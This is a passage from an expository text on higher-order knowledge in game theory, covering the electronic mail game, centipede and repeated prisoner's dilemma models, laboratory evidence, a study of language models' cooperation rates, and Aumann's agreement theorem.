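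Lederman allows that an assumption other than rationality may be at fault. The proof also assumes common knowledge that a general who believes two things separately believes both together, and dropping that assumption would block the proof too.

### One hasty player

Lederman's model of the mail game shows how this works with probabilities. The payoffs are the same as in the joint venture, and each message has a 1/10 chance of getting lost. Ann and Bob each have two possible types, which we call hasty and patient.

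| Type | Belief about the other player | Chooses B after sending | Rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty Ann | Bob is certainly hasty | 1 or more messages | No |
| Hasty Bob | Ann is hasty (60%) or patient (40%) | 1 or more messages | Yes |
| Patient Ann | Bob is hasty (60%) or patient (40%) | 2 or more messages | Yes |
| Patient Bob | Ann is certainly patient | 2 or more messages | Yes |

Hasty Ann's only mistake is choosing B when her computer has sent exactly one message. In that case B is worth −11/19 to her, as in the original induction, because even a hasty Bob chooses A if the message got lost.

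This mistake gives hasty Bob a good reason to choose B when his computer has sent one message. If Ann is hasty, she is choosing B, and he gains 1. If she is patient, there is a 10/19 chance that she has sent only one message and is choosing A, so B is worth −11/19. Overall, B is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 11/19 = 7/19 to him. Patient Ann can make the same calculation about Bob after her second message, so B is also worth 7/19 to her. Patient Bob, after his second message, is certain that Ann is choosing B.

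If both players are patient, each is rational and certain that the other is rational. But patient Ann thinks Bob may be hasty, and a hasty Bob would think Ann may be irrational. Their rationality is therefore mutual knowledge of order 1 but not of order 2. They choose B once each computer has sent two messages.

The model extends to any finite order of mutual knowledge of rationality. One way to extend it is to have patient Bob think it 60% likely that Ann is patient and 40% likely that she is a still more patient type who waits for three messages. We then add a Bob who waits for three, and so on. Each new type thinks it 60% likely that the other player is one step less patient, so B is always worth 7/19 at the message count where that type switches. An Ann and a Bob who each wait for ten messages have mutual knowledge of their rationality to order 17, yet they still eventually choose B.

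### How much doubt is enough

In *Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game*, Takamiya and Tanaka (2006) assume it is common knowledge that Ann chooses A when her computer sends nothing. They prove that rational players can then both choose B only if their computers exchange enough messages to raise the order of mutual knowledge of the payoffs above the order of mutual knowledge of rationality.

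To see why, suppose a rational Ann chooses B. She must think it possible that Bob is choosing B at the lower of the two counts he might have, since otherwise A would be better for her. If Bob is rational at that count, he must think it possible that Ann is choosing B at a still lower count. The chain continues down to a Bob who has received no messages, and he would not choose B if he were rational. So at least one player in the chain must be irrational. If ten messages have arrived and the players have mutual knowledge of their rationality to order ten, every player in the chain is rational, so they cannot both be choosing B.

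Doubt about rationality does not always help the players coordinate on B, however many messages arrive. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 5% chance that Bob chooses B whatever happens, and a 95% chance that he is rational and always chooses A. Her expected payoff from B is 0.05 − 1.9 = −1.85, so she chooses A, and a rational Bob who knows this has no reason to switch to B. In an example of this kind by Takamiya and Tanaka, the players still fail to coordinate on B even though Ann is never certain that Bob is rational, so there is no mutual knowledge of rationality.

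Lederman's model succeeds because one type, hasty Bob, has a very large doubt. He thinks it 60% likely that Ann is irrational, and a probability of 11/30, or about 37%, would be enough for him to choose B. But hasty Bob can be rare. The same probability is enough at every later step, so each step up the chain can be up to 19/11 times as likely as the one below, leaving little probability for the irrational player at the bottom.

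Takamiya and Tanaka calculate the minimum probability of the irrational type for a similar chain, which starts with a Bob who chooses B even when he has heard nothing. With the joint venture's payoffs and ε = 1/10, their formula gives a minimum of about 0.3% if nobody waits for more than five messages, and about one in 77,000 if some players wait for ten. If a player who chose B alone lost 5 instead of 2, the irrational Bob's probability would have to be more than half, however long the chain.

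This helps explain why Germano and colleagues found that fading confidence in rationality removes the discontinuity, while steady high confidence does not. Suppose the players are always at least 64% sure of each other's rationality, at least 64% sure of each other's confidence, and so on. When Ann has sent one message, the chance that Bob is choosing A is then at least 0.64 × 10/19, or just over a third, so she stays out. The same calculation applies after any larger number of messages. A moderate doubt that is the same at every order therefore doesn't change what the players do, but a serious doubt at a single remote order can make B possible.

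### Players who reason a few steps

The players in Lederman's model can still think through every order of belief, unlike those in the level-k model, where each player above level 0 is sure that the other is exactly one level below.

Strzalecki applies this to the mail game, starting with level-0 players who choose B whatever their computers show. A level-1 player expects the other to choose B, so she also chooses B unless the venture is, or probably is, a fraud. A level-2 Ann who has sent one message worries that it got lost and that a level-1 Bob is therefore choosing A, so she chooses A unless she has sent a second. The number of messages a player requires before choosing B rises by one for every two levels.

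| Level | Ann chooses B after sending at least | Bob chooses B after sending at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 messages | 0 messages |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 51 | 50 |

Players at any given level choose B after enough messages, but no single number of messages is enough for every level. As the level rises without limit, behaviour approaches Rubinstein's result. Whether these players act as they would with common knowledge of the payoffs therefore depends on their beliefs about each other's limits, as well as on the limits themselves.

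In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, a player thinks the other could be at any lower level, with probabilities proportional to how common those levels are. Suppose a fifth of players are at level 0, and each level is 80% as common as the one below it. After sending one message, Ann chooses B if she thinks there is at least a 37% chance that Bob is at level 0. At level 3 she thinks the chance is 41%, so she chooses B. At level 4 she thinks it is 34%, so she waits for a second message. But at every level above 0, Bob thinks Ann will probably choose B after one message, so he also chooses B after one message. Ann therefore never has to wait for more than two messages, whatever her level.

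Strzalecki's general condition for such a limit on the messages needed is, roughly, that players at higher and higher levels do not keep putting too much weight on opponents just below themselves. With ε = 1/10, they can put at most about 63% on them. The condition holds if players put 60% on the level immediately below and spread the rest over all lower levels, but it fails in the plain level-k model, where they put 100% on the level immediately below.

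The result holds even if some players reason without limit, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know their own share. They can then count on more than two-thirds of the others to choose B after enough messages, so they choose B too.

### Players who lose count

People may also follow an induction only roughly. *The E-Mail Game Revisited* (Dulleck, 2002) studies players who cannot tell some message counts apart. Suppose Ann can't distinguish 17 sent messages from 18, but counts correctly otherwise, and both players know this. If each chooses B from 17 messages onwards, both are doing what is best for them.

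When Ann sees "17 or 18", there are four possibilities, and Bob has sent fewer than 17 messages in only one of them. With ε = 1/10, the probability of that one is 29%, so Ann's expected payoff from B is 0.71 − 0.58 = 0.13. If she could tell that she had sent exactly 17, the probability would be 10/19, or about 53%, and she would choose A. Once Bob has sent 17, he is sure that Ann has sent 17 or 18 and is choosing B.

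This one lapse affects what the players do at every higher count. With 30 messages sent, Ann knows as much about the payoffs and the count as Rubinstein's player does, yet she can choose B. The discontinuity also disappears. If the venture is sound, both players reach 17 messages 3% of the time when one message in ten gets lost, but 97% of the time when one in a thousand does.

Bob will choose B at 17 as long as the probability that Ann loses count is at least 37%. Dulleck also considers players who are more likely to lose count as the numbers grow, and finds that they can choose B beyond some critical number of messages.

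Coarse counting does not always help, though. If both players count in blocks of three, and each block overlaps equally with two of the other player's, the induction moves from block to block instead of from message to message. Coarse counting also fails if Bob's only mistake is to confuse receiving no messages with receiving a few, because he then has to allow for a fraud.

### When several outcomes are stable

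All these models make B possible in one particular game. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, ask more generally whether predictions become less fragile if players are not quite certain that everyone reasons without limit. In their framework, a player of depth 1 has beliefs about the payoffs but none about the other player's beliefs, and acts as though the other might do anything. A player of depth 2 also has beliefs about the other's beliefs about the payoffs, and so on, and some players' depth has no limit.

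One example is an investment game in which θ is either 2 or −1. Suppose a player thinks both values equally likely, so that θ is 1/2 on average. She should invest if the other player is more than 50% likely to invest, and otherwise stay out. If she has depth 1, either action is reasonable, and remains so if her view of θ changes slightly. Either action is also reasonable for a player of depth 2 who has the same view of θ and is sure that the other player has depth 1 and shares that view. The same reasoning extends to every finite depth.

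The next player in the series reasons without limit but is sure that the other player's reasoning stops somewhere. The player after her is sure that the other reasons without limit, but also sure that he thinks her reasoning stops. Heifetz and Kets repeat this step to reach players who have mutual belief, to any finite order, that both reason without limit. Both actions are still reasonable for these players, and remain so after any small enough change in their beliefs.

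Weinstein and Yildiz's structure theorem shows that if unlimited reasoning is common belief, a suspicion at some high order that θ makes one action dominant can leave only one reasonable action. For Heifetz and Kets's players, the reasoning almost certainly ends before such a suspicion could matter.

In van Damme and Carlsson's investment game, players who receive a signal of 0.4 with very small errors must stay out if unlimited reasoning is common belief. If it is mutual belief only to some finite order, however high, Heifetz and Kets find that both investing and staying out can be reasonable, and that both can survive small changes in belief. They also construct models in which every strict equilibrium survives. An economist could then predict that players will invest, because that is better for both, or that they will stay out, because that is safer. Both predictions would be robust, so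 robustness would not help her choose between them.

This stability depends on what we count as a small change. Heifetz and Kets treat a player who stops at depth 5 as far from one who stops at depth 6, even if their first five orders of belief are the same. They argue that a researcher who observed enough orders could tell the two apart. Someone who thinks a person's depth is vague, or varies from day to day, may find the stability less convincing.

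### Other doubts, other outcomes

Each of these models avoids Rubinstein's result by assuming an imperfection that can lead players to choose B. If level-0 players always choose A or toss a coin, every higher level chooses A, as in the plain A/B game. If Ann suspects that Bob is irrationally timid, she has one more reason to choose A. Even in Lederman's model, the rational types don't have to choose B. If hasty Bob expects patient Ann to choose A at every message count, B is worth at most 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 to him after one message, so he chooses A. The models therefore show that nearly rational players can choose B, but predicting that they will requires evidence about the doubts they actually have.

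A second objection is that common knowledge, or something close to it, reappears elsewhere in these models. In Lederman's table every type chooses B after two messages, so the players are commonly certain that two are enough. Takamiya and Tanaka acknowledge this feature in their own models and suggest reading it as a shared practice about how many messages are enough. Dulleck assumes that the players have common knowledge, or at least common belief, of how likely Ann is to lose count. In Strzalecki's framework it is common belief that each player thinks the other reasons less deeply, though they cannot both be right.

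The players do not need to share a cutoff, however. Suppose we extend Lederman's chain indefinitely by adding types who wait for four messages, five messages and so on. Every type except hasty Ann is still rational, but there is no longer any number of messages at which the players are commonly certain that both will choose B. They still need a shared understanding of how the types' beliefs are related, and it is unclear how two strangers would acquire it.

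Someone could add to the story that the generals have common belief in their rationality. They would then be unable to attack, as Lederman accepts. But the intuition that attacking makes sense is about people, and two people can both be rational without being certain of each other's rationality, let alone commonly certain. Lederman compares the assumption to treating an object as a point in physics, which simplifies calculations and often gives the right answer, but sometimes gives a wrong one. Morris, by contrast, sees the mail game as a sensible starting point for studying bank runs and currency crises. Takamiya and Tanaka find the two views compatible, since Rubinstein's result can be a good guide when players have good reason to be confident of each other's rationality to a high order.

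Behaviour can therefore jump at the limit of common knowledge of rationality, just as it can at the limit of common knowledge of the payoffs. If rationality is common knowledge, players must choose A after any finite number of messages. If it is mutual knowledge only to some finite order, they can choose B after enough messages, but raising that order while holding the number of messages fixed eventually rules B out. Rubinstein's players exchange finitely many messages and have common knowledge of rationality, whereas real players have mutual knowledge of it only to a finite order.

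## Games played over many rounds

So far, Ann and Bob have each made a single choice without seeing the other's. In longer games, such as a series of trades, each sees what the other has done before acting again. A move can then be evidence about the player who made it, so doubts about rationality can grow or fade during the game.

### Reasoning back from the end

In the centipede game, two players take turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a growing sum of money, which ends the game, or passes. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) uses the following payoffs, shown here for six moves.

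| Game ends when | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Ann takes at move 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Bob takes at move 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody ever takes | 8 | 7 |

Backward induction starts at the last move. Bob prefers 8 to 7, so he takes at move 6. Ann foresees this, so she takes at move 5 and gets 6 instead of the 5 she would get by passing. Bob foresees that at move 4 and takes too, and so on back to move 1. Ann takes at once and gets 2, while Bob gets 1. If they had always passed, Ann would have got 8 and Bob 7.

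The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other loses 1. Defecting is better in any single round, whatever the other player does, so if there are 100 rounds, both defect in the last one. Nothing they do in round 99 can change this, so they defect in round 99 as well, and in every earlier round. Each ends up with 0, when each would have had 100 if both had cooperated throughout.

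The induction cannot start without a known last round. Suppose there is always a 90% chance of another round, and each player cooperates until somebody defects, then defects for good. A player who defects gains 0.5 now but gives up future cooperation worth 9 on average, so cooperating is an equilibrium. Ideal play is therefore discontinuous in the length of the game. Ideal players defect throughout a game of a million rounds, but they can cooperate in an endless one if they are patient.

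### What to believe after a surprise

Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if players move one at a time, see every earlier move and have common knowledge of their rationality, they reach the backward-induction outcome. His assumption covers every point at which a player might have to choose, including points she knows the game will never reach.

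Critics ask what Bob should believe if Ann passes at move 1. The case for taking at once depends on what he would do after a pass, but she would not pass if their rationality were common knowledge. Ken Binmore has argued since 1987 that rational players would not necessarily keep to backward induction after such a deviation. In *Checkmate* (2009), Levitt, List and Sadoff summarise Philip Reny's version of the argument. Each player may start out believing that the other is rational, that the other believes the same of them, and so on, but this common belief cannot survive Ann's pass. Bob's later moves then need not follow backward induction, so passing may be rational for Ann.

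For example, suppose Bob is certain that Ann will take at once. If she passes, he decides that she always passes, so he waits until move 6 to take 8. Ann foresees this, so she passes twice and takes 6 at move 5. Each does what is best given their beliefs. Each may also have started out certain that the other was rational, certain that the other was certain of this, and so on. Bob wrongly thought that Ann expected him to take at move 2, in which case taking at once would have been rational for her.

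This could not happen if Bob had known what Ann would do, since nobody can know something false. Dekel and Gul distinguish knowledge from certainty, which is belief with probability 1 and can be mistaken. They consider common certainty of rationality the more natural assumption, but it does not imply backward induction. It allows every strategy that survives after weakly dominated strategies (those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse) are removed once and strictly dominated ones are then removed repeatedly. In the six-move game, this procedure rules out only passing at the last two moves.

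Aumann's 1998 proof for the centipede game avoids the question of what players would believe after a surprise. It assumes common knowledge that both players choose rationally at every move that play reaches. Suppose move 3 is the last move that play could reach. At move 2, Bob then knows that if he passes, Ann will take at move 3 and leave him with 3. He can take 4 instead, so play would never reach move 3. The same argument rules out every other move after the first as the last one play could reach. Aumann stresses that the proof requires absolute certainty, and that in some other games it is not enough to assume rationality only at the moves reached.

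Balkenborg and Winter show in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* that backward induction requires only that each player know the players will be rational at later decision points, not that they were rational at earlier ones. It therefore still works if Bob treats Ann's pass as a slip she won't repeat, but fails if he takes it as a sign of how she will play later. With real people, the second reading is often more sensible, since someone who has passed once may well pass again.

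### How small a doubt is enough

At move 1, Ann can take 2 or pass. If she passes, she gets 1 when Bob takes and can take 4 when he passes back, so she either gains 2 or loses 1 compared with taking at move 1. If Bob passes with probability p, her average gain from passing is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, so she breaks even when p is 1/3.

Suppose there is a small chance that Bob always passes, and that otherwise he is rational and knows that Ann is too. If each player has only one move, a rational Bob takes, so Ann passes only if the chance that he always passes is at least 1/3. In a longer game, a much smaller chance is enough, because a rational Bob also has a reason to pass.

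Suppose each player has two moves and the chance that Bob always passes is 1/9. If a rational Bob always took at his first move, then passing would convince Ann that he always passes. She would pass again, and he could take a larger sum at his second move. So he should sometimes pass. But if he always passed at his first move, Ann would learn nothing from it and would take at her second move. In equilibrium, a rational Bob passes at his first move a quarter of the time. A pass then raises Ann's estimate that he always passes from 1/9 to 1/3, which makes her indifferent between taking and passing at her second move. The total chance that Bob passes at his first move, whether or not he is rational, is 1/9 + 8/9 × 1/4 = 1/3, so Ann is indifferent at her first move too.

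Each additional pair of moves divides the required doubt by three.

| Moves per player | Smallest chance that Bob always passes at which Ann is willing to pass at move 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 1 in 9 |
| 3 | 1 in 27 |
| 6 | 1 in 729 |
| 7 | 1 in 2,187 |
| 10 | 1 in 59,049 |
| 20 | about 1 in 3.5 billion |

If the chance is 1 in 1,000, Ann takes at once when each player has six moves, but passes at first when each has seven. When each has a hundred, Ann is certain to pass at her first 94 moves and Bob at his first 93.

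Whether backward induction approximates the behaviour of nearly ideal players therefore depends on the order in which we take two limits. For a game of fixed length, Ann takes on her first move once the doubt is small enough, as backward induction requires. If we instead fix the doubt and lengthen the game, the share of moves at which both players pass approaches 100%. With a hundred moves each, the first limit has little practical value, because nobody could be as sure of another person as Ann would need to be. She takes on her first move only if the chance that Bob always passes is below about 1 in 5 × 10^47.

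### Reputation in the prisoner's dilemma

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues proved a similar result in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982). Suppose Bob assigns a small probability δ to Ann being able to play only tit-for-tat, and probability 1 − δ to her being rational. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

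A rational Ann could gain at most 1.5 in a round by defecting while Bob cooperates, but it would then become common knowledge that she is not a tit-for-tat player, and both would defect from then on. If she keeps imitating tit-for-tat, Bob has a reason to cooperate. With n rounds left, he can expect at least δn − 1 by cooperating until she defects, since he gets n if she really is a tit-for-tat player and loses at most 1 if she isn't. Ann's total from imitating tit-for-tat stays within 2.5 of his. So the more rounds remain, the more her reputation is worth, and when enough remain, it is worth more than the 1.5 she could gain by defecting.

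If a is the payoff of a lone defector and b that of a lone cooperator, the number of rounds in which anyone defects is at most

$$\frac{2a-4b+2\delta}{\delta}+\frac{2(2a-5b+2\delta)}{\delta\,\min\{1,\;2-a-b\}}.$$

This bound does not depend on the length of the game. With a = 1.5, b = −1 and δ = 0.01, at least one player defects in at most 2,306 rounds, whether the game has ten thousand rounds or a million. In any equilibrium for which no other is better for both players, all the defections come in the last 703 rounds. Kreps and colleagues point out that these bounds are far from tight. Even when Bob is certain that he faces tit-for-tat, the second bound allows defections in the last ten rounds, though he would defect only in the last one.

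The order of limits matters here as well. In a game of fixed length, the players defect almost all the time once δ is small enough. If δ is fixed instead and the game is long enough, they cooperate in almost every round.

Bob himself doesn't have to doubt Ann for the two to cooperate. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which he almost certainly knows that she is not a tit-for-tat player, but she isn't sure that he knows. She imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he gains from it too. They extend this argument to higher orders of knowledge, showing that cooperation until near the end can be rational as long as it is not common knowledge that Ann is not a tit-for-tat player. Higher-order doubt can therefore lead to cooperation in a long repeated game, whereas it prevents cooperation in the electronic mail game.

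The outcome still depends on the kind of doubt. Suppose Bob thinks Ann might prefer mutual cooperation to defecting while he cooperates. If Ann has no such doubt about Bob, both defect throughout. If she does, there is an equilibrium with cooperation until the last few rounds, but there are also equilibria without long cooperation. Weinstein and Yildiz later proved that every finitely repeated game with types committed to a plan, such as tit-for-tat, is strategically equivalent to one in which nobody is committed to a plan and the players are unsure only about the payoffs of single rounds.

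Doubts about the number of rounds can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of this number, T, is enough. In the equilibria it describes, the players always know T to within one round. With probability 1 − ε, they know T exactly, and T is mutual knowledge of order εT. For example, if ε = 1% and T = 10,000, the order is 100.

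A fourth kind of imperfection is a willingness to ignore small gains. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) trace this explanation of cooperation to the economist Roy Radner. If Bob cooperates until somebody defects, Ann can gain at most 0.5 more than she would by cooperating to the end, and she does so by defecting in the last round. Over a hundred rounds this averages 0.005 per round, so a player who ignores gains that small can cooperate throughout.

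Small doubts do not always favour cooperation. In infinitely repeated games, patient ideal players already have many equilibria, with payoffs ranging from those of constant cooperation down to the least that each player can secure alone. Weinstein and Yildiz extended their structure theorem to these games and showed that each of these payoffs is the only rationalizable one for some types arbitrarily close to the ideal ones.

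### Centipede games in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) tested backward induction with real money. In the four-move version, the first player could take 40 cents and leave the second 10. Each pass doubled both amounts and gave the other player the chance to take the larger one. If both players always passed, the first got $6.40 and the second $1.60. The 138 students each played repeatedly but met each opponent only once.

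Most students passed at their first move. According to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in the Caltech magazine *Engineering & Science*, only one of the 138 took at every opportunity, and nine always passed. Later games tended to end sooner, as students learned from having passed once too often. In a repetition of the study, described in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), play moved towards immediate taking somewhat faster.

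Passing at first may have been a good choice. With these payoffs, it costs the first player 20 cents if the other takes and gains $1.20 if the other passes back, so the break-even probability is 1/7. By the same reasoning as before, a 1 in 49 chance that the other player always passes is enough to justify passing at first in the four-move game, and a 1 in 343 chance is enough in a six-move game. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed that students suspected a few of the others were altruists who passed to make the total larger. With some allowance for mistakes, this model fitted the results well.

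A follow-up experiment cast doubt on the explanation that some players are altruists. The two sums started out equal and each pass moved money from one to the other, so passing no longer increased the total. An altruist should take at once, just as a selfish player should, because an even split is the fairest outcome. Yet more than half of the games continued past the first move. Palfrey and two colleagues then fitted a model to both sets of results in which people sometimes make mistakes, make costly ones less often, and know that others make mistakes too.

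Chess players are used to reasoning backwards, so one might expect them to take at once. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69% of chess players who moved first did so, including every Grandmaster. In the laboratory, according to the working paper of the same name, students reached the backward-induction outcome ten times as often when they faced chess players as when they played each other. This suggests that beliefs about the opponent matter, as well as a player's own skill.

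Levitt and colleagues closely copied the field experiment at two American chess tournaments in 2008 and got the opposite result. The tournaments had first prizes of $10,000 and $30,000. Only 3.9% of 102 first movers took at the first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did. Those who passed at the first move earned $44.85 on average, compared with $4 for those who took.

The same players also took part in a purer test of backward induction. In a "race to 100", two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on. In 57% of games, somebody had found this solution by the time the total reached 10. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on, and players solved only 13% of games at the first opportunity.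 Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. The ten of them who moved first in the centipede game all passed.

Failing to take at once is therefore poor evidence that someone cannot reason backwards. Self-interest combined with doubt about the opponent can't explain all the passing either, since 37% of the players who reached the last move passed there, giving up $64 for certain. Levitt and colleagues suggest that chess players are used to cooperative arrangements, such as agreeing on a draw before a game, but this doesn't explain why the players in the earlier study behaved so differently. By the calculation above, a self-interested first mover should take at once in this six-move game only if she thinks the chance that her opponent always passes is below 1 in 343. The Grandmasters who all took at once may have been unusually confident in their opponents or recognised the textbook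 solution.

In experiments, people who must state a whole plan in advance often choose differently from people who respond move by move. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore compare three ways of asking for choices in six centipede games.

### Learning when to stop cooperating

Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma long seemed to contradict each other, because players defected earlier as they gained experience in some experiments and later in others. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one, in which students played up to 30 repeated games, each with a new partner. Each player earned 51 points per round for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the "easy" version, a lone defector earned 63 points and a lone cooperator 22. In the "difficult" version, the lone defector earned 87 and the lone cooperator 5.

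Embrey and colleagues measure how risky it is to start by cooperating. They suppose that the other player either always defects or cooperates until somebody defects, and calculate how likely the second strategy must be for a player to do as well by using it as by always defecting.

| Version | Rounds | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
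|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% | 3.0% |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Difficult | 8 | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Difficult | 4 | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% | 3.2% |

The games in the two middle rows require the same confidence, and their rates of first-round cooperation do not differ significantly, although one game is twice as long as the other. This counts against the common view that people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back through more rounds. A longer game makes successful cooperation more valuable, while trying it still risks only one bad round.

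With experience, students increasingly adopted threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until a planned round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. In the new experiment, the share of play consistent with such a strategy rose from 60% in the first game to 85% in the last. Cooperation early in the game rose because students stopped defecting erratically in those rounds. But the best reply to someone who plans to defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6, so the planned round gradually became earlier. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation typically broke down about one round earlier for every ten games played. The results of earlier experiments seemed to conflict because the balance between the rise in early cooperation and the earlier breakdown varied.

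People thus learn in the direction backward induction predicts, but it can be a poor guide to what they do at any given time. Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning model for each student and simulated up to a thousand games. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation was still declining at the end, yet first-round cooperation could remain above 80% even after long experience. With the difficult payoffs, the same simulated students' cooperation fell below 10% in under 50 games.

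The evidence for the reputation theory is mixed. Andreoni and Miller tested it directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it predicts behaviour well. In the simulations by Embrey and colleagues, the most cooperative students slowed the decline of cooperation, but only to a limited extent. Students also changed their beliefs a good deal from one game to the next, whereas the 1982 model describes a single game between players who already understand the equilibrium. However, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected of each other in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* and found the answers generally accurate.

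### Language models with a known last round

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six language models the instructions from an earlier experiment with human players. The models played prisoner's dilemmas that lasted one, two or four rounds, and others in which each round had a stated probability of being followed by another. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| Player | One round | Four rounds | 75% chance of another round |
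|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10.3% | 21.4% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 21.1% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5% | 30.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 25.0% | 40.6% | 65.9% |
| o1 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 came very close to backward induction in the four-round game. But they also almost always defected when there was a 75% chance of another round, even though cooperation can be an equilibrium with this experiment's payoffs whenever that chance is at least 54%. So their defection in the four-round game may not have come from reasoning back from the last round, since a model that defects in every prisoner's dilemma would have produced much the same results.

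Wording had a large effect on Claude 3.5. It cooperated 37.5% of the time when told that there would be one round, but 100% of the time when told that the chance of another round was zero, although these are the same game. Each model made only about 32 choices in the one-round condition, and newer models have since replaced all six. Four rounds are also too few to show much about reputation. A better test would vary the number of rounds over a much wider range and tell each model how likely its opponent is to be a tit-for-tat player.

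## Agreement and trade

Common knowledge limits what people can believe about the world, as well as what they can do in a game. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people must give an event the same probability if they start from the same prior (their probabilities before either gets any private information), update it by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities on new information), and have common knowledge of the probabilities they each end up with for that event. This holds even if they have learned quite different things about it.

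### Why common knowledge forces agreement

The proof uses the fact that if a proportion is the same in every group, it is also the proportion in the whole. Suppose it is common knowledge that the true situation is one of 50 equally likely cases, and nothing narrower is common knowledge. Ann's information tells her whether the true situation is in a group of 30 or a group of 20. If it is common knowledge that she gives the joint venture a 60% chance of being sound, she must give it that chance in both groups. The venture is then sound in 18 of the 30 cases and 12 of the 20, or 30 of the 50. Bob's information may divide the 50 cases differently, say into 10 and 40. If his opinion is also common knowledge, it must also be the same in both of his groups, so it equals the share of sound cases among all 50, which is 60%.

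Ann and Bob can know each other's opinions and still disagree. Aumann's example has four equally likely cases, and we can suppose that the venture is sound in the first and the fourth. Ann learns whether the true case is one of the first two or one of the last two. Bob learns only whether it is the fourth. In the first case, Ann thinks the probability that the venture is sound is 1/2, and Bob thinks it is 1/3. Ann knows Bob's opinion because he would hold it in both of the cases she considers possible, and Bob knows hers because it is 1/2 in every case. But Bob can't rule out the third case. In that case Ann would consider the fourth possible, and in the fourth Bob would be certain that the venture is sound. So he doesn't know that she knows his opinion.

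### Disagreement at any finite order

A longer chain of cases allows a larger disagreement at a higher order of knowledge. The following example simplifies one in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023). Ann and Bob each read one of three reports on the venture, and all 324 cases are equally likely.

| Number of cases | Venture | Ann reads | Bob reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sound | Report 1 | Report 1 |
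| 1 | Fraud | Report 1 | Report 1 |
| 8 | Fraud | Report 2 | Report 1 |
| 24 | Sound | Report 2 | Report 2 |
| 72 | Fraud | Report 3 | Report 2 |
| 216 | Sound | Report 3 | Report 3 |

Ann thinks the probability that the venture is sound is 3/4, whichever report she reads. Bob thinks it is 1/4 after report 1 or 2, but after report 3 he is certain that the venture is sound. Suppose both read report 1. Their opinions are then mutual knowledge of order 3, even though they are 50 percentage points apart. They are not mutual knowledge of order 4, because Bob thinks Ann may have read report 2. If she had, she would think that he may have read report 2 as well. In that case he would think that she may have read report 3, and after report 3 she would think that he may be certain.

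Adding 648 frauds and 1,944 sound cases in the same pattern raises the order to 5, and further additions can raise it as far as we like. Ann and Bob can therefore have almost common knowledge of opinions that are 50 points apart, whereas common knowledge would require their opinions to be equal. *Limit-agreeing to disagree* (Bach and Cabessa, 2016) gives another example of people who disagree despite having almost common knowledge, in Rubinstein's sense, of their opinions.

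Ann and Bob can end the disagreement by repeatedly stating their opinions. Ann says 3/4. Bob learns nothing from this, since she would say it after any report. Bob says 1/4, which shows that he didn't read his report 3. If Ann had read her report 3, she would now know that the venture is a fraud, so when she repeats 3/4, Bob learns that she didn't. Bob's second 1/4 rules out his report 2, and Ann's third 3/4 rules out her report 2. Bob now knows that both read report 1, and he changes his opinion to 3/4. Although both repeat the same numbers until Bob changes his opinion, every statement after the first conveys new information.

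Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the number of possible cases is finite. Statements can rule out cases only so many times, and once they stop, the opinions are common knowledge. Their paper *Rational Dialogues* adds that any finite sequence of opinions could be the start of a rational exchange, unless one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. So even wild changes of mind don't prove that either person is irrational.

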